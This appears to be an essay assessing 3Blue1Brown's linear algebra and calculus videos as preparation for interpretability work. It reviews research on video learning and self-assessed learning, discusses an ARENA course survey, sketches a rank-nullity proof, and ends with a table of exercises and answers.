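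Research on similar videos often measures people's reactions to them rather than what viewers learn. *Manim for STEM Education* (2025) describes lessons made with Manim, Sanderson's animation software, and evaluates them by viewers' likes and comments. *From Content Generation to Learning Support* (2026) reports how 32 instructors rated computer-generated teaching videos on qualities such as clarity, pace and logical flow. Neither result shows whether viewers could solve problems after watching.

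In the forum thread *What exercises go best with 3 Blue 1 Brown's Linear Algebra?*, one learner calls the channel a much better introduction than anything else they had tried. But the videos had only about one exercise per concept, too few for the learner to check whether they understood it. They looked for practice problems on Khan Academy and Brilliant, which introduced the ideas in a different order and with different explanations, and they eventually gave up. 3Blue1Brown has since added interactive exercises to its written lessons.

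### Learning and the feeling of learning

People can also be wrong about how much they have learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split each course into two groups. Each group had a class on static equilibrium and a class on fluids, one as a lecture and the other as an active session.

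Both versions used the same slides and handout of sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active session, students tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around to help, and then saw the same solution.

At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question multiple-choice test. Active sessions raised test scores by 0.46 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about two-thirds of the lecture group, but students rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly, and warn that a "superstar lecturer" could make students prefer lectures that teach them less.

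That warning seems to fit Sanderson, whose explanations are unusually clear. However, the experiment compared two kinds of live class, and the active group had an instructor's help as well as problems to solve. Students took the tests straight after class, so the tests didn't measure how much they remembered later.

More experienced students may also be better at judging how much they have learned. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students who had all finished at least a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school felt they had learned more in the interactive session than in the lecture. Many newcomers to interpretability also have degrees.

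Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that a lecturer's fluency, or how smoothly they present, didn't affect how much students learned from an online lecture but did bias their impressions of their learning and of the instructor. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues reached a similar result in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) followed up a 2013 experiment by Carpenter and others in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, and found that fluency can also affect actual performance. A polished presentation may therefore help, but a viewer's confidence after watching one is weak evidence of learning.

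### ARENA's survey

The best-known data on newcomers to interpretability have the same problem. ARENA asked the 26 people who completed its course in May and June 2026 to rate their own skills out of 10 at the start and end.

| Skill | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Basics of neural networks | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 | about 6.3 |
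| Identifying circuits in a model | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Building a one-layer transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 |

These gains aren't evidence about 3Blue1Brown's videos. The participants had spent weeks writing code in pairs, with lectures every morning and teaching assistants on call. The survey had no comparison group and can't separate the effects of any of these. None of the ratings covers linear algebra or calculus. ARENA had also chosen the participants from about 570 applicants, and 12 of the 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one.

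The ratings are also self-assessments, and at Harvard self-assessments moved in the opposite direction to test scores. ARENA tried to check for this, but only with another self-assessment, which asked participants at the end whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most thought so, many of the rest thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought too high.

One participant praised the teaching assistants for patiently going over "the math parts again and again". Some participants said they got through only about half of the material in the interpretability week. The mathematics can evidently take time even for a strong group with expert help, although one comment isn't enough to tell how common that is.

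### Adding questions to a video

Viewers can make a video more like the active sessions at Harvard by stopping to answer questions. *A Closer Look into Recent Video-based Learning Research* (2023) finds that 39% of controlled experiments on the characteristics of teaching videos tested interactive features such as quizzes.

*Harnessing active engagement in educational videos* (Kestin and Miller, 2022) reports the experiment most relevant to 3Blue1Brown's style. Kestin and Miller made four versions of the same physics demonstration, varying the visuals and the amount of active engagement, and tested viewers before and after. Embedded questions increased learning, and the increase was larger when the video also had enhanced visuals. Viewers of well-animated videos therefore still have good reason to practice, and the animation may make that practice more productive.

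Newcomers to interpretability usually watch a video and then read something harder. Krebs, Braschoß and Eitel tested that sequence in *Does watching an explainer video help learning with subsequent text?*, with 133 psychology and teaching students at a German university. The students either watched a five-minute video about test anxiety or read its 800-word script. Some in each group then answered six questions. Finally, everyone studied a ten-page chapter on the topic and took a test.

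Answering the questions improved test results for students who had watched the video but worsened them for students who had read the script. Among students who answered the questions, the video group did better than the script group mainly because they gave better answers, not because they spent longer on them. The harm to the script group is hard to explain.

The video also seemed easier and more interesting than the script. Students underestimated themselves, although Krebs and colleagues had considered that this might make them overconfident. Kuepper-Tetzel (2024) points out in *To Prompt or Not To Prompt* that the added interest didn't make students engage more with the chapter. The study was online, which gave the researchers less control, and its topic requires no mathematics, so the details may not carry over to linear algebra.

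The questions are easy to adapt. Kuepper-Tetzel lists several that ask students to define the main idea, think of their own example, and write down what was difficult and what to watch for in the text. After the chapter on dot products, a viewer could define a dot product without looking, make up two vectors whose dot product is zero, and note anything unclear before reading a paper on linear probes.

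Questions may work partly because they make people pause and spend longer on a video. *Learning from interactive video* criticises earlier studies for not separating the effect of this extra time from the effect of practice. The distinction matters more to researchers who want to know why questions help than to someone studying alone, who gets both.

### Which subjects suit video

The largest body of evidence on video in higher education is a 2021 review by Noetel and colleagues, which covers 105 randomised studies with 7,776 students, according to *Study Finds Use of Video Boosts Learning* (Schaffhauser, 2021). *Videos May Improve Student Learning* (AACSB, 2021) reports that the review found small gains when video replaced other teaching and larger gains when video was added to existing teaching. The extra study time may explain part of the larger gains.

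Trenholm and Marmolejo-Ramos (2024), in *When Video Improves Learning in Higher Education*, doubt that these results apply to every subject. More than 80% of the studies were in health sciences such as medicine and nursing, where, they say, students mostly learn facts and procedures. They expect that if there were enough studies of abstract subjects such as pure mathematics, those studies would show negative effects.

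Their own reanalysis of the data only partly supports that prediction. The average effects remained positive. When video replaced other teaching, students gained less in "hard" fields, which include the natural sciences, than in "soft" ones (0.15 compared with 0.37 standard deviations). When video was added to other teaching, students in hard fields tended to gain more, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.08). For a technical subject, the evidence favours watching videos alongside a course over watching them in place of one. A graduate course called *Introduction to mathematics for researchers* uses 3Blue1Brown's linear algebra videos in this way, to support its module on vectors and matrices.

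Watching more videos may not improve results. *Exploring University Students' Engagement with Online Video Lectures* (Lin, Aiken and colleagues, 2016) tracked how students used 78 videos in a mechanics course at Georgia Tech and found little correlation between engagement with the videos and course performance. By the end of term, fewer than 40% of students opened the lecture videos, while over 80% still opened the videos they needed for laboratory work. This fits Nanda's advice to start a project early and go back to the mathematics when the project requires it.

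### Do pictures help or hinder abstraction?

A learner who does plenty of exercises could still start from the wrong kind of explanation. Sanderson argues for pictures because students who can only calculate may not notice what they are missing until they work with people fluent in linear algebra. In TubeGraph's summary of his argument, these colleagues seem to perform "utter magic" because they pick the right tool at once and know roughly what the answer should be. A picture gives that kind of rough answer. For example, picturing a head's OV matrix as flattening space is enough to see that it has no inverse.

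The case against the videos is that a drawing always includes more than the definition. An arrow on a screen has a length and makes an angle with every other arrow, but a vector space only has to allow addition and scaling. Chapter 16 of the linear algebra series treats functions as vectors, so you can ask for the angle between x and x². The usual inner product multiplies two functions together and integrates the result over some range. The angle is about 14° if the range is 0 to 1 and exactly 90° if it is −1 to 1. Neither answer is more correct, which will baffle a student who thinks every vector space comes with angles. The same student might mistake the cosine between two keys in an attention head for a fact about what the model computes.

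Trenholm and Marmolejo-Ramos also argue that video may encourage students to trust "feelings of rightness" over slow reflection, because people process images faster and more automatically than printed text. Much of their evidence for this comes from research on television, and watching television is very different from studying a lesson on matrices that the student can pause.

These objections apply more to stopping at pictures than to starting with them. The linear algebra series opens with three views of a vector, and students need practice moving between them. In *AI Readiness Arcade*, a refresher for people about to study machine learning, Rudzicz recommends both 3Blue1Brown series but tells students, "Don't get stuck on the intuition phase." He has them calculate the same matrix product by rows and then by columns, and predict the answer before they run any code. Axler's textbook suits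 a later stage because, as one reply in the forum thread notes, it emphasises abstract spaces and assumes readers have already met basic methods of calculation, such as row reduction.

### One theorem as a picture and as a proof

Chapter 7 of the linear algebra series illustrates the **rank-nullity theorem** without proving it. A matrix that flattens the plane onto a line sends a line of vectors to zero. Flattening three-dimensional space onto a plane also sends a line of vectors to zero, and flattening it onto a line sends a plane of vectors to zero. In each case, the rank and the dimension of the null space add up to the dimension of the original space. The theorem also gives the 704 dimensions that a head in GPT-2 small must map to zero.

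The pictures make the theorem easy to believe but cover only three cases, while the proof covers every linear map M from an n-dimensional space. Suppose the null space of M has k dimensions.

1. Choose k vectors that form a basis of the null space, then add n − k more vectors to get a basis of the whole space.
2. Every vector is a combination of these n vectors. M sends the first k to zero, so every output is a combination of what M does to the other n − k.
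3. These n − k outputs are independent. If some combination of them were zero, the same combination of the added vectors would lie in the null space, so the first k vectors could make it too. But a basis makes each vector in only one way, so every number in the combination must be zero.
4. The outputs therefore fill n − k dimensions. The rank is n − k, and adding k gives n.

The proof uses only addition and scaling, not length, angle or shape, so it holds in 768 dimensions and for polynomials as well as arrows.

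When a matrix flattens the plane onto a line, that line can also be the set of vectors the matrix sends to zero. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) sends every vector to a multiple of (1, 0), and the vectors it sends to zero are also the multiples of (1, 0). The dimensions still add up to 2, as the rank-nullity theorem requires, but the two lines together don't span the plane. Working through this example corrects the impression, easy to get from the pictures, that the two lines must be different.

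A picture can help you see why a theorem might be true and remember it, but a proof shows which parts of the picture you can rely on. For example, Sanderson's plot of 10,000 supposedly near-perpendicular vectors looked right, but someone checked it and found that it was wrong.

### Exercises for the missing topics

Rudzicz pairs the linear algebra series with MIT's free course 18.06SC and suggests *OpenIntro Statistics*, a free textbook, for probability. Another reply in the forum thread recommends the exercises in Gilbert Strang's linear algebra textbook because the book is structured similarly to the series.

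The table lists a suggested source and exercise for each main topic that the two series leave out or only touch on. A student who can do an exercise without help, and explain why the answer is right, probably knows enough to start using the topic.

| Topic | Where to learn it | Exercise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsquare matrices | MIT 18.06SC or Strang's textbook | Find the rank and null space of the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6). | The rank is 1. The null space is a plane spanned by (2, −1, 0) and (3, 0, −1). |
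| Spaces without a standard basis | Axler's textbook | Write 3 + x in the basis 1, x and in the basis 1 + x, 1 − x. | (3, 1) and (2, 1) |
| Orthogonal projections | Georgia Tech's linear algebra course, part 4 | Find the matrix that projects the plane onto the line through (3, 4), and check that applying it twice changes nothing more. | Rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64) |
| Singular value decomposition | Georgia Tech's linear algebra course, part 4 | Find the singular values of the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1). | √8 and √2, for inputs along (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
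| Gradients and Jacobians | Khan Academy's multivariable course | Find the Jacobian of the function that sends (x, y) to (x²y, x + 3y), at the point (1, 2). | Rows (4, 1) and (1, 3) |
| Backpropagation | ARENA's free tutorials | Write the backward pass for a small ReLU network, then nudge each weight by 0.001 to check it. | The two sets of slopes agree closely, except where a nudge crosses a bend. |
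| Log likelihood | *OpenIntro Statistics* | A model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Find the log likelihood. | About −4.61 |
| Nearly perpendicular vectors | "Toy Models of Superposition" | Generate 1,000 pairs of random vectors in 768 dimensions and find the typical size of their cosines. | About 0.036 (root mean square) |
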